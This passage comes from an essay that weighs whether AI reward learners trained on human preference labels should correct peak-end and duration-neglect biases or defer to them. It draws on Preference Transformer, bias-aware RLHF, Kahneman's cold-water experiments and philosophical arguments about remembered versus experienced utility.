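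The network could also divide the labels into weights and rewards differently. It could fit the series 2-5-8-4 equally well with four weights of ¼ and rewards of −8, −12, −12 and +8, which also give −6. For clips of four moments, an agent that maximises the sum of these rewards maximises four times the remembered score, so it defers to the labels. Two networks could therefore predict every label identically but train agents that behave in opposite ways. The designer could rule out the second solution by making each reward depend only on the current moment, so that only the weights could reflect the rest of the clip. But some tasks need rewards that depend on the past. Kim and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, for which the reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has completed. An agent whose reward depended only on the current step failed to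 learn the task.

Even if a model cleanly separated weights from rewards, it would still be unclear what the weights mean. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues found that the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These moments may have stuck in the labellers' memory, but they also affected what followed, since a robot on its back is unlikely to reach the goal. Leaving out the weights removes a distortion if they reflect memory, but if they reflect importance, it may remove part of what the labellers were trying to convey, unless the reward already contains it. A designer could test this by showing people clips of equally striking events that have no consequences, such as a flip from which the robot immediately recovers. If the weights still rose as much, memory or salience would be the better explanation.

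The method worked well on standard tasks. Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves, and compared agents trained on different rewards:

| Tasks | Plain sum, no memory | Plain sum, recurrent network | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
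| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The first two rows are scores relative to an expert, and the last is the percentage of successful attempts. In the maze, Preference Transformer scored more than twice as high as either alternative. These comparisons change both the network type and the weighting, so we can't tell from them how much the weights contributed. The method also did well with labels from a program that chose the clip with the higher total reward. Those labels had no human weighting to capture, so part of the advantage probably comes from a better network.

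The methods it was compared with did worse with human labels than with the program's labels on some of the easier tasks, and people often disagreed with the program about which clip was better. This supports the view that people do not simply add up rewards. But in the example Kim and colleagues give, people disagreed because they noticed which way the robot was heading, which is closer to foresight than to a peak-end effect.

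### In the loss

A third approach keeps the plain label model and gives suspicious labels less influence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* has a language model estimate the probability D that a person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own β:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k determines how abruptly it falls. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with D = 0.2 then has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so the learner practically ignores it. D refers to the answer the person chose, not to the question. If someone avoids the bias on a question designed to provoke it, the label keeps its full influence.

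The experiments used questions with a known correct or least biased answer. Each question had four artificial labels, three favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct one. A reward model learned from these labels, and a second language model was trained on its rewards. On the larger dataset, this model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 2% for models trained on the same labels with a fixed β. With five biased labels for every correct one, accuracy with the method was still 53.5%. On the smaller dataset, accuracy was 49.2% with the method and 9 to 10% with a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions.

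A question with three biased labels and one correct label shows why this works. Let x be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. With β = 1 for all four labels, the best fit is x = −ln 3 ≈ −1.1, so the biased answer wins. If the biased labels have D = 0.6 and the correct one has D = 0.2, the best fit is x = 5.6, because the one trusted label outweighs the three distrusted ones.

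Every mix of labels in the paper included some that favoured the correct answer. If all labels carry the same bias and get the same D, they also get the same β, so the method cannot trust some labels more than others. In the cold-water experiment, the ignoring learner gave the extra half minute a total reward of 0.80 with β = 1. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that total to 8.0. Trusting all the labels less makes the painful water look better, because at a lower β it takes a larger difference in reward to produce the same majority. In practice, limits on the size of the rewards would reduce this effect, but the sign would still be wrong.

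The method could produce the right sign if the language model treated the two choices differently. Suppose it assigns D = 0.6 to every choice of the long trial and D = 0.2 to every choice of the short one. The best-fitting total reward for the extra half minute is then −5.9. But this number depends mostly on how confident the language model is that preferring the long trial is a mistake, and little on what the students chose. If the students had split evenly between the trials, it would be −6.7. If they had chosen as they did but the language model had assigned 0.5 and 0.3, it would be −2.9.

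The learner also can't assume that the students who chose the short trial were adding up their pain. Some of them felt little relief at the end of the long trial, and for them the peak-end rule predicts a roughly even split between the two trials. Their labels may therefore have come from the same rule as everyone else's. Keeping only the labels that agree with a sum doesn't ensure that the labelers were summing, and it discards the comparisons in which the two rules disagree, such as those about whether to prolong an unpleasant episode.

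It is also unclear whether a language model could recognise a peak-end label. The smaller dataset covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not the peak-end rule. The larger one comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), who selected from a list of 188 biases the 30 most often discussed in connection with management decisions, with a few substitutions. It includes neither the peak-end rule nor duration neglect. The nearest biases it includes are probably the availability heuristic (judging something by how easily examples come to mind) and hyperbolic discounting.

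The missing test matters because the method's success depended heavily on how well the language model could identify each bias. For the 21 biases where it picked out the more biased answer over 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by at most one point.

Such a test could follow the design of Malberg and colleagues, who give a model two versions of a decision that differ in one detail and measure how much its answer changes. For the peak-end rule, one version could describe discomfort levels of 2, 5 and 8, and the other could describe the same series with a final 4 added. They found each of the 30 biases they studied in at least some of 20 models. Those models are now old, but a designer should still check whether the language model used as a judge rates the longer series as less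 unpleasant.

Passing that test would not be enough. Statistics or logic can settle most of the questions in the smaller dataset, so a language model can identify a wrong answer from the text. A preference for one holiday over another contains no such error. The language model would need an estimate of how good each day was to detect that the label conflicts with the sum, and that is what the reward learner is meant to learn.

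### After the label

An agent can favour peaks even if the designer has recovered the moment rewards correctly, as Veselý and colleagues' small network did under some training settings. The designer can easily check for this by comparing the values the trained agent assigns to episodes with equal total reward but different peaks, such as 8, 2, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 5, 5, allowing for any discounting of later rewards. If the agent consistently assigns higher values to the episodes with higher peaks, the cause is the training, and further work on the labels won't remove this preference.

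An agent's success at its task is weaker evidence that the correction worked, because a useful reward can differ from the one the labeller had in mind. Early and colleagues suggest that their agents sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true rewards because the learned rewards were easier to train on, and that some errors in the predicted rewards may even have helped.

Human comparisons of the finished agents can be misleading for a different reason, which is that the people comparing them may weight peaks and endings just as the original labellers did. Kim and colleagues used this kind of test. They watched pairs of runs by agents trained on different rewards, without knowing which was which, and preferred those of Preference Transformer. Most of the cold-water students would prefer the deferring agent's choice to the correcting agent's, so a designer who relied on this test would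 conclude that the correction had failed. Judged by reports that people make during the episode, the correcting agent would do better.

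## The case for correcting: what was lived through

Labels cannot show whether peak-end weighting is a mistake, so a designer who wants to correct it needs an argument that doesn't depend on them. The best-known such argument starts from the cold-water experiment.

### The argument from the longer trial

The argument has four steps:

1. The long trial contains everything in the short trial, followed by another half minute of pain.
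2. Adding pain to an episode makes the episode worse.
3. The long trial is therefore worse than the short one.
4. Someone who chooses the worse of two episodes, and gains nothing by it, makes a mistake.

This is a dominance argument, meaning that one option is worse than the other in one respect and equal in all others. It doesn't require measuring pain exactly, because the conclusion is the same whether the extra half minute was at −7 or at −1.

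Step 4 depends on the students having gained nothing from the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham* that interviews after the experiment revealed no hidden benefit. The students had not wanted to test their endurance, and all of them pulled their hand out as soon as they were allowed to. None described the end of the long trial as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so they did not choose the long one for the feeling afterwards. Their cold-water paper adds that the students simply chose the trial they disliked less in retrospect, rather than accepting pain in exchange for a better memory. One student, after comparing the lengths of the two trials, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

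Six students thought the long trial had been the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference in length. It is easier to say that these students made a mistake than to say it of those who knew which trial was longer and chose it anyway.

More practice doesn't seem to remove the preference. In a later experiment, people heard ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer repeating the longer one, and this did not change over ten decisions.

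Showing people both options together does remove the effect. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who compared written profiles of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one, whereas most people who judged such profiles one at a time followed the peak-end rule. This is good evidence that people accept step 2 once they see that it applies. However, the people who compared profiles were choosing between descriptions and had not felt either trial.

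A defender of memory would deny step 2, which assumes that a moment of pain makes an episode worse whatever surrounds it. They can accept that the extra half minute hurts, and that nobody would choose it by itself, but still deny that it makes the whole episode worse. The value of an episode might depend on how it unfolds or on what the person remembers of it, and a gentler ending could improve both.

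Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, supports that assumption by arguing that pain is bad in itself, so it doesn't matter who feels it or when in an episode it comes. A surgeon who has finished a painful procedure therefore shouldn't add milder pain at the end, even if the patient would then judge the whole experience less bad. Broome treats enjoyment differently because its value lies in being good for the person who has it, so that person's own valuation should count. If someone would prefer a concert to end right after the best piece, it should end there, even though they would miss some pleasant music.

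For a reward learner, this would mean correcting labels about pain and deferring to labels about pleasure. Broome compares the difference to the common view that a couple has a duty not to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to have one whose life would be happy. He also concedes that the evidence suggests such an asymmetry can't be worked out coherently. A holiday planner would need a third rule for weighing pain against pleasure, since most holidays contain both.

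Other philosophers dispute the conclusion. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and interprets the students' choices in other ways, arguing that a false memory of pain need not make a preference irrational. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports this view with research on pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, finds it plausible that more pain is worse than less, but argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

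For reward learning, whether the students chose what was better for them matters more than whether they were irrational. The patient with amnesia who cannot remember which toaster shocks him is reasonable to be indifferent between them, but he would still be better off with the one that doesn't.

### Total utility as a sum

*Back to Bentham* builds a general theory around step 2. If we plot how good or bad each moment felt against time, total utility is the area between the curve and the neutral line, with area below the line counted as negative. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this in 1881, imagining an instrument that continuously recorded a person's pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues ask what someone must accept for this area, or something close to it, to be the right measure.

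They restrict the theory to cases where a "separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. They add that such cases certainly exist but don't include all human outcomes.

The 1997 paper has four axioms. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, discusses them together with six further assumptions from a paper that Kahneman published in 2000, which is where several of the names below come from. These are the conditions that matter most here:

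| Condition | What it requires | Does the peak-end rule satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | A moment's rating covers everything relevant to how it feels, including tiredness from earlier and dread of what is coming | Not applicable, since it concerns the ratings |
| Stable neutral point | Zero always stands for the same feeling, neither good nor bad | Not applicable, since it concerns the ratings |
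| Neutral time | Adding time that feels neutral leaves the total unchanged | No |
| Monotonicity | Making a moment better never makes the total worse | Yes |
| Separability | A part contributes the same amount whatever comes before or after it | No |
| Time neutrality | Every moment has the same weight, whenever it occurs | No |

The dominance argument requires only the conditions on neutral time and monotonicity. Adding half a minute that feels neutral to the short trial leaves the total unchanged. Making that half minute painful cannot improve the total, and it turns the short trial into the long one. The long trial therefore cannot be better than the short one, and it is worse if added pain always lowers the total.

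The peak-end rule departs from this reasoning when the neutral half minute is added. With the round numbers used earlier and w = ½, the short trial scores −8. Adding a neutral half minute raises the score to −4, because the episode now ends at 0. Making that half minute painful, with an ending at −6, lowers the score to −7. The long trial still scores one point higher than the short one only because adding the neutral half minute raised the score by four points. Anyone who uses this rule to defend the students' choice must therefore accept that half a minute of feeling neither good nor bad makes a painful episode less bad. A calm ending may well soften the memory of the episode, but it doesn't change anything felt during the original minute.

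The rule violates separability too. An episode with moment rewards of −8 and −1 scores −4.5, which is better than the −5 scored by an episode with rewards of −5 and −5. If the same third moment, at −2, is added to both, the scores become −5 and −3.5, and the ranking reverses. The rule also violates time neutrality because it gives the last moment extra weight. The discomfort series 2-5-8-4 has a remembered score of −6, but the same ratings in the order 8-5-4-2 score −5, even though the total reward is −19 in both cases.

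These conditions don't quite justify adding up the raw ratings. If the ratings only put moments in the right order, each one has to be converted into a value before it is added. Suppose one episode is a minute at −8 and another is three minutes at −4. Adding the ratings gives −8 and −12, so the longer episode is worse. But if badness grows with the square of the rating, the totals are −64 and −48, and the shorter one is worse. The paper's fourth axiom removes the choice of conversion by requiring that equal differences between ratings mean equal differences in feeling. Without that axiom, somebody has to judge how to weigh intensity against duration. In Mitrouchev's example, a planner who considers one minute at −5 as bad as two minutes at −3 must rescale the ratings so that −5 counts twice as much as −3.

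The judgment of an episode that mixes pleasure and pain can also depend on the scale. An hour at +9 followed by twenty hours at −1 has a peak-end score of 4 but a sum of −11. The favourable judgment would be right only if the pleasure was more than twenty times as strong as the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that such duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. The dominance argument, by contrast, does not depend on the scale.

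### Whether order and timing matter

Mitrouchev considers separability and time neutrality the most questionable parts of the theory. In one of the paper's examples, John plays football and drinks a beer. If the football comes first, he rates the game at 6 and the beer at 7, for a total of 13. If the beer comes first, he rates it at 5 and the game at −3, because he has to run on a full stomach, for a total of 2. It seems odd to say that order makes no difference.

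The usual reply is that the theory allows the order of events to matter, because order can change how the events feel. Separability concerns the order of the feelings themselves, and requires that a 6 followed by a 7 be worth as much as a 7 followed by a 6. John's two afternoons don't test this because they have no ratings in common.

Kahneman and Riis illustrate the reply with someone who wins the lottery twice. Winning $1,000 brings less joy after winning $1,000,000 than before it, and the second prize might have to be $100,000 to feel as good as $1,000 did as the first prize. If so, winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 has the same total utility as winning $1,000,000 and then $100,000.

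Mitrouchev is not satisfied with this reply. If every rating already reflects what came before and what the person expects next, changing the order will change the ratings, so it is unclear what rearranging them could mean. The paper suggests limiting separability to episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. This limit would matter for predicting how John would feel on a different afternoon, but it matters less for comparing two completed series of ratings, which is all the axiom requires.

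The reply still creates a problem for reward learning. To satisfy inclusiveness, the reward for "drinking a beer" has to depend on what John did earlier, so a learner cannot use a fixed value. But a reward that depends on the past can also include the peak-end weighting, as Early and colleagues' network could. Making rewards flexible enough for separability to be plausible therefore makes it harder to tell whether the learner has corrected the labels.

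One can also reject separability outright. Kahneman and Riis imagine a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in one decade than in another, and see no compelling reason why the order should affect how good her life has been. Someone who thinks a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same feelings, will disagree. This is the dispute over step 2 on a larger scale, and the axioms cannot resolve it because they assume one side's answer.

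Kahneman and colleagues defend time neutrality on the grounds that the total for a whole episode is the same whenever someone works it out, so there is no particular moment from which to discount the others. Decisions are different because people make them at a particular time, and so naturally give more weight to the near future. Weighting all moments equally also doesn't make all events equally important. Graduating from college matters more than most days because people look forward to it and recall it for years, but the theory counts those feelings when they occur and gives the day itself no extra weight.

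Mitrouchev objects that people may have their own reasons for weighting time unequally. Someone who rates getting up for work at −2 and playing with a cat in the evening at 7 may care less about the mornings. Mitrouchev then considers an answer from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a person who cares about future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This person would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, and Parfit calls that irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less. A person can have good reasons to choose the greater pain, such as penance or becoming tougher. Mitrouchev leaves open whether people always need such reasons.

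The cold-water result is only a weak challenge to time neutrality, because the students never claimed that the final seconds deserved extra weight. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Correcting a student who said "I know it hurt more in total, but I care about how things end" would be much harder to justify.

Even if every minute counts equally, minutes can be measured by the clock or as the person felt them. A minute in cold water can seem very long. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen finds it intuitive that felt duration should count, but argues that no known account of what felt duration is makes this plausible. If Mogensen is right, a reward learner can measure duration by the clock.

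### Everything felt, and the rest of a life

Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks what would justify the "separate value judgment" that the theory requires. To call a choice a mistake, someone must be confident that the total covers everything that matters about the episode, and Read proposes two conditions for this.

One is comprehensiveness, which requires the measurement to capture everything the person feels at each moment. A guest who rates a party may report only how enjoyable it is and leave out a worry about medical results. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

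The other is personal independence. An episode is independent if it could be placed in any life without changing the rest of that life. A party fails this test because the guest looks forward to it and remembers it. Extending the episode to include these effects eventually makes it as long as the person's life, and Edgeworth had already required the sum to run into the infinite future. Read could not think of any episode that passes, and provisionally concludes that the theory may apply to very few cases or none.

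Even short physical pain is not always isolated from the rest of a life. Mitrouchev grants that such pain is an easier case, since people in a brief experiment have little time to adapt and a simple scale from bad to good suits pain better than it suits most experiences. But Read, who had a painful colonoscopy as a PhD student, still doubles up in fear at the thought of it.

But Read's conditions are stricter than a comparison between two episodes requires. The episodes can affect the rest of a life, as long as any differences outside them favour the better episode or are too small to reverse the ranking. The cold-water trials probably meet this weaker standard. The known difference afterwards was in relief, which was stronger after the short trial and so adds to the case for it. Unmeasured feelings such as fear are unlikely to have favoured the long trial during the first minute, because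 the students had no indication that the trials would differ, and half of them did the long one first.

The colonoscopy trial is less clear. The extra time lasted at most three minutes with an average pain rating of 1.7, so it added no more than about 5 points of pain if we multiply minutes by ratings. If the better memory later spared the patient six minutes of dread at a level of 1, the longer procedure would have the lower total. The researchers didn't measure later dread, so nobody knows whether this happened. A correcting learner that stops adding when the doctor removes the instrument could therefore choose the procedure with the higher total of pain and dread.

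Read also gives an example that better measurement would not resolve. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. His moment-by-moment ratings might well have been lower than those of someone with a happy and unremarkable life, yet he might have preferred his own life. Read adds that totaling one person's feelings leaves out effects on others, as when a profiteer enjoys a day at other people's expense.

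Kahneman and colleagues' restriction already allows for such cases, since they never claimed that only feelings matter. Another response is to keep the sum but change what goes into it. Kahneman and Riis suggest asking people whether they want their present situation to continue or to end, which would count hours of absorbed work as good even if they are not pleasant. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* gives axioms under which a person's preferences over experiences follow the total intensity of preference over time. These approaches might give van Gogh's hours at the easel a higher value, but they would still omit the worth of the finished paintings, because it doesn't belong to any moment of his experience. Kahneman later doubted that people want to maximise the sum of their moments, which supports the case for deferring.

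### Where a learner can defend a sum

Correction is easiest to defend when an agent must decide whether to prolong something unpleasant for a person who will feel it, and the aftermath is much the same either way. The designer then needs to know only that the added moments are worse than neutral. A rule against adding unpleasant moments merely to improve an ending would be enough. The agent wouldn't have to maximise a sum, and the designer would be committed to much less than a full correction requires.

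Choosing between a short intense episode and a long mild one also requires a scale. The correcting holiday planner chose five pleasant days over one excellent one only because it added up the daily ratings as they stood. If a day's true value were the square of its rating, the total would no longer favor the five days. The designer can't determine which scale is right from peak-end labels alone.

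It might help to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest. For the long cold-water trial, accurate answers would be 90 seconds and about −7.7, and multiplying them gives roughly the −690 found by adding up the moments. This method ensures that duration is counted, but people may still give too much weight to the peak and the end when they recall the average. It also treats the ratings as amounts, so it doesn't settle the question of scale.

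Pooling labels from many people also assumes that their feelings are measured in a common unit. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, show that measuring pleasure by its duration can fix each person's zero but not the size of the unit. One person's −4 may be as bad as another's −8, and we can't find out from this kind of measurement. In their example, Peter's utilities for two options are 5 and 4 and Paul's are 2 and 3, so the options tie at 7. Peter's numbers multiplied by 100 describe his feelings equally well, but the totals become 502 and 403. A learner that adds up moments across people therefore needs a common unit from somewhere else. The cold-water argument avoids this problem because it compares two trials for the same person.

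Most of the argument for correcting does not carry over to labels about behaviour that nobody feels. Pain is bad in itself, but a robot's run involves none. Whether a run's rating should be the sum of its moments depends on the task. Adding makes sense for energy use, because each unit counts the same whenever the robot uses it. It makes much less sense when a robot carries a parcel carefully for nine minutes and then drops it at the door. A labeller who rates that delivery low because of its ending is probably judging it correctly. Replacing the rating with a sum of nine good minutes and one bad one would train the robot as if the drop hardly mattered.

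## The case for deferring: what is remembered

The four main arguments for trusting hindsight over the sum of the moments support the importance of memory much more than they support the peak-end weights. Someone can care a great deal about having good memories of a holiday without believing that the holiday was worth the average of its best moment and its last one. Showing that memory matters therefore isn't enough to justify training an agent to maximise the peak-end score.

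### Satisfaction with a life

Kahneman's experiments provide much of the evidence for correcting labels, but he came to doubt that people want what a learner that corrects them would provide. In 1999 he regarded people's evaluations of their lives as biased reports of what they had felt. *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (Alexandrova, 2005) quotes his conclusion that governments should try to raise measures of experience, not of satisfaction. In a 2005 chapter, Kahneman and Riis withdrew part of this view. They wrote that such evaluations are more than flawed measures of experience, because they influence decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives. They still called the choice of the longer cold-water trial misguided.

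By 2018 he had gone further, telling Haaretz in an interview that Mitrouchev quotes, "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term." He had defined happiness as what people experience here and now, and he had come to think they wanted to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. That November, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he gave this as one of his reasons for leaving happiness research and added that memories are the only thing people get to keep.

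Accounts differ on how far Kahneman changed his mind. According to a friend's tribute published by the Economics Observatory, he eventually decided that life satisfaction was the best measure. Kahneman himself was more hesitant at a conference in Oxford in July 2022. He said that he "gave up on happiness as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation in its place, and that he had moved on to other things because he was baffled. He also limited the point to long-term decisions and said that he preferred experiences in the short term, which would include ninety seconds in cold water.

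Even if people want satisfaction above all, satisfaction isn't the same thing as a high peak-end score. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* reports that Kahneman thought satisfaction rested mostly on comparisons. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of 1,018 working women in Texas in which income correlated 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment over a particular day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, but reported slightly better moods. Income and marriage are neither peaks nor endings, and someone who is proud of a forty-year marriage values its length, which the peak-end rule ignores.

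An assistant that plans someone's evenings could therefore fail to make them satisfied whether it corrects or defers. The women in Texas rated their enjoyment of time with friends at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 6, so an evening with friends might well beat an evening of study on both its sum and its peak-end score. The person might still look back on the studying with more satisfaction if it led to a qualification. To learn this, the assistant would need judgments about goals and longer stretches of life, not just ratings of single evenings.

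People also may not want satisfaction above all. At the Oxford conference, the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan said that about 60% of a few hundred students at the London School of Economics would choose life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, and 40% the reverse. He also argued that people's goals may be a poor standard, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Kahneman replied that he didn't know what it would mean to maximise experience over the long term.

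Another version of the argument comes closer to supporting the peak-end rule. Mitrouchev quotes a 2005 paper by Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden, which suggests that people could view life as the accumulation of a stock of memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. If the album holds a snapshot or two from each episode, and its value is the value of its snapshots, then an episode's length shouldn't count, and its peak and end might. But more good pictures also make the album more valuable. A one-week holiday and a two-week holiday, both at a steady 6, each have a peak-end score of 6, while two separate one-week holidays would add two pictures worth 12 in total. An agent trained to maximise the album's value would therefore split long pleasant episodes into many short, distinct ones, which an agent that maximises the score of one episode at a time has no reason to do.

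### What people learn only afterwards

Moment rewards can't reflect information that nobody had at the moment. Alexandrova uses this to argue that a sum of momentary ratings can't be a general measure of well-being. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman lives happily with a partner and then discovers he has been using her for his own ends. She might decide that during that period she was happy but not doing well, both happy and doing well, or neither. Alexandrova thinks the woman could justify any of these answers, depending on how she weighs what she has learned, and that it would be arbitrary to deny her the chance to revise her judgment.

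People also revise their judgments because of their values. A mountaineer may look back on a gruelling expedition and decide that it was as good as life gets, whatever a record of their feelings during the climb would show. Someone thrilled by a rival's failure may later feel ashamed and refuse to count the thrill as happiness.

A defender of the sum can reply that shame is unpleasant, so it will lower the total when the person feels it. Alexandrova answers that this misses the person's judgment that they weren't happy then, which they have made in addition to feeling bad now. She accepts that the pleasure occurred and that nothing can change this. But the person can revise their verdict on how well things were going, and researchers usually treat that verdict as part of well-being.

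This is a good reason not to replace every overall judgment with a sum, but it doesn't support peak-end weights. The reasons for revising a judgment have little to do with how intense a moment was or when it came. Suppose the woman rated every day before the discovery at 6. The peak-end score for that period is 6, whichever of the three verdicts she reaches. If the episode also includes the day of the discovery, rated −8, that day is both the peak and the end, so the score is −8, again regardless of her verdict. Similarly, the score for the mountaineer's expedition would depend on how the summit and the last day felt, even if the mountaineer valued the expedition out of love for mountains.

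Alexandrova doesn't think designers should simply trust memory either. She sees a trade-off between accuracy about what people felt and the benefits of reflection, and wants researchers to find conditions that keep memory biases small. When feelings matter alongside dignity and autonomy, she suggests an interview where people review their momentary ratings and update them in light of their values. For colonoscopies, she allows that the sum of the momentary ratings may be the right measure, because avoiding unnecessary pain may matter more than anything else.

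A reward learner could collect labels from such interviews. If people could see the whole record and still gave the ending extra weight, a designer would have a much better reason to defer to that weight than a quick rating provides.

### Order, endings and goals

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of how good its moments are. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins well and declines. He thinks the improving life is better, even if the moments in the two lives are equally good overall. Kahneman and Riis, by contrast, see no compelling reason to care about the order of the feelings themselves.

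The peak-end rule ranks this pair of lives as Velleman does. With equal weight on the peak and the end (w = ½), moments of 2, 4, 6 and 8 score 8, while the same moments in reverse score 5. But the improving life scores higher because its best moment comes last, and moments of 8, 2, 2 and 8 also score 8 without any steady improvement.

Velleman's explanation fits the rule even less well. In his view, later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, rather than simply counting for more. He imagines ten years of an unhappy marriage followed by years of contentment. In one version, the couple divorce and the contentment comes from a second marriage, so the ten years look wasted. In the other, the first marriage matures, and the troubled years become the foundation of the later happiness. The moments could be equally good and come in the same order in both versions, so the sums and the peak-end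 scores would be equal even if the second version is better.

Endings have a special role when someone is pursuing a goal. In Conversations with Tyler, Kahneman said that achieving or failing to achieve a goal colours the whole experience of trying. This is probably the best argument for giving an ending extra weight, but the outcome deserves that weight, and the last moment's feeling can be a poor guide to it. Suppose the final stretch of a marathon is the most painful part, at −8. If the episode stops at the finishing line, its peak-end score is −8, although the runner may value the day because they finished. The milder last half minute didn't help the cold-water students reach any comparable goal.

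### Memories as further experiences

A bad memory can hurt again each time it comes back. Read distinguishes this from using memory to measure a past experience, as the music lover does when he reports how good the symphony was overall. Giving that report needn't feel like anything. But when he thinks of the scratched disc a week later and is disappointed again, the remembering is a new experience with its own moment rewards.

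The worked cold-water example shows how much difference this could make. The extra half minute of the long trial averages −7, so it costs 210 units of pain. In return, the remembered score improves from −8 to −7. Suppose that each second of thinking about a trial feels as bad as its remembered score. The better memory then spares the student one unit for every second of recollection:

| Seconds spent recalling the trial | Total for the short trial | Total for the long trial |
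|---|---|---|
| 0 | −480 | −690 |
| 100 | −1,280 | −1,390 |
| 210 | −2,160 | −2,160 |
| 600 | −5,280 | −4,890 |

The long trial is better overall only if the student spends at least 210 seconds recollecting it. That figure assumes that remembering cold water hurts as much as feeling it, which is rarely true. If recollection is a tenth as intense, the student would have to spend 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes, and few people would think about having had a hand in cold water for that long.

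This calculation uses the correcting learner's standard, the sum of moment rewards, but continues the sum after the hand leaves the water. It uses the peak-end rule only to predict how the recollections will feel, and any better predictor could replace the rule.

The longer sum and the peak-end rule can also lead to different choices. The rule ranks the long trial higher even if the student never thinks about it again, and the trial's score would not change if it included another ten minutes at −6. With those ten minutes, the long trial is 3,810 units worse than the short one, so it would take more than an hour of recollection at full intensity to justify choosing it.

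Holidays are a more promising case, since people often take them partly for the memories. In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) described three weeks in Antarctica as the best holiday he had ever taken, and estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes thinking about it in the four years since. He wondered why people give memories so much weight when they spend so little time on them, though he admitted that he might be unusual in how little time he spent on his.

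For the earlier holiday planner, spending equally on all five days gives a sum of 7.07 and a remembered score of 1.41, while spending everything on the last day gives 3.16 for both. Suppose a full day of thinking about the holiday is worth as much as the holiday's remembered score. Spending everything on the last day then gives the higher total after about 2.2 days of recollection, or 36 hours if a day has 16 waking hours. At Kahneman's rate, that much recollection would take more than three centuries, but someone who thought about the holiday for ten minutes a week would reach it in about four years.

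So the deferring agent's plan might be better for people who often return to their memories. Testing this would require data on how often they do so and how it feels, which a rating given on the flight home doesn't provide. Researchers could collect these data over the following months with the experience-sampling method that Kahneman and Riis describe, in which a hand-held device prompts people at random moments to report their current situation and feelings. Mitrouchev suggests that remembered utility can count towards the total at every moment when it plays a role, but acknowledges that such a broad measure may be hard to apply.

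The remembered score may not predict whether a recollection is pleasant. As Read points out, recalling a bad experience can feel good and recalling a good one can feel bad. A traveller might give a low rating to a trip that ended with a missed ferry and a night on a bench, then enjoy telling the story for years.

Mitrouchev also questions whether someone who values only feelings can dismiss a memory for being false. He uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which gives people pleasant experiences of a life they aren't living. If only feelings matter, being deceived by the machine does no harm, so it seems odd to object when a patient falsely remembers less pain. But a defender of the sum can count any relief the false memory brings and still deny that the memory is good evidence of how much the procedure hurt.

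### Pain that leaves no memory

Philosophers who defended the cold-water students appealed to more than later recollections. Beardman, replying to Broome, offered alternative readings of the students' choices and argued that each brings out different values that bear on what a doctor should do. Donald Gustafson took her side in *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences*. He speculated that preferences based on peaks and endings make biological sense, and concluded that doctors face no pressing moral problem here.

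Kahneman also offered a biological explanation, saying in Conversations with Tyler that the intensity of pain measures how severe a threat is, while its duration matters much less in evolutionary terms. This may explain why people remember peaks, but it doesn't give a learner much reason to maximise peak-end scores. A habit of memory that helped people avoid injury could easily mislead a patient who knows that two procedures are equally safe and wants the less unpleasant one.

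If an episode's value depended entirely on the memory of it, an episode that left no memory would be neither good nor bad. In *The remembering self vs the experiencing self*, Pollock (2012) reports that many people, including Kahneman, would accept an operation without anaesthetic as long as they didn't remember it. Pollock would not, and calls their willingness callous towards the experiencing self.

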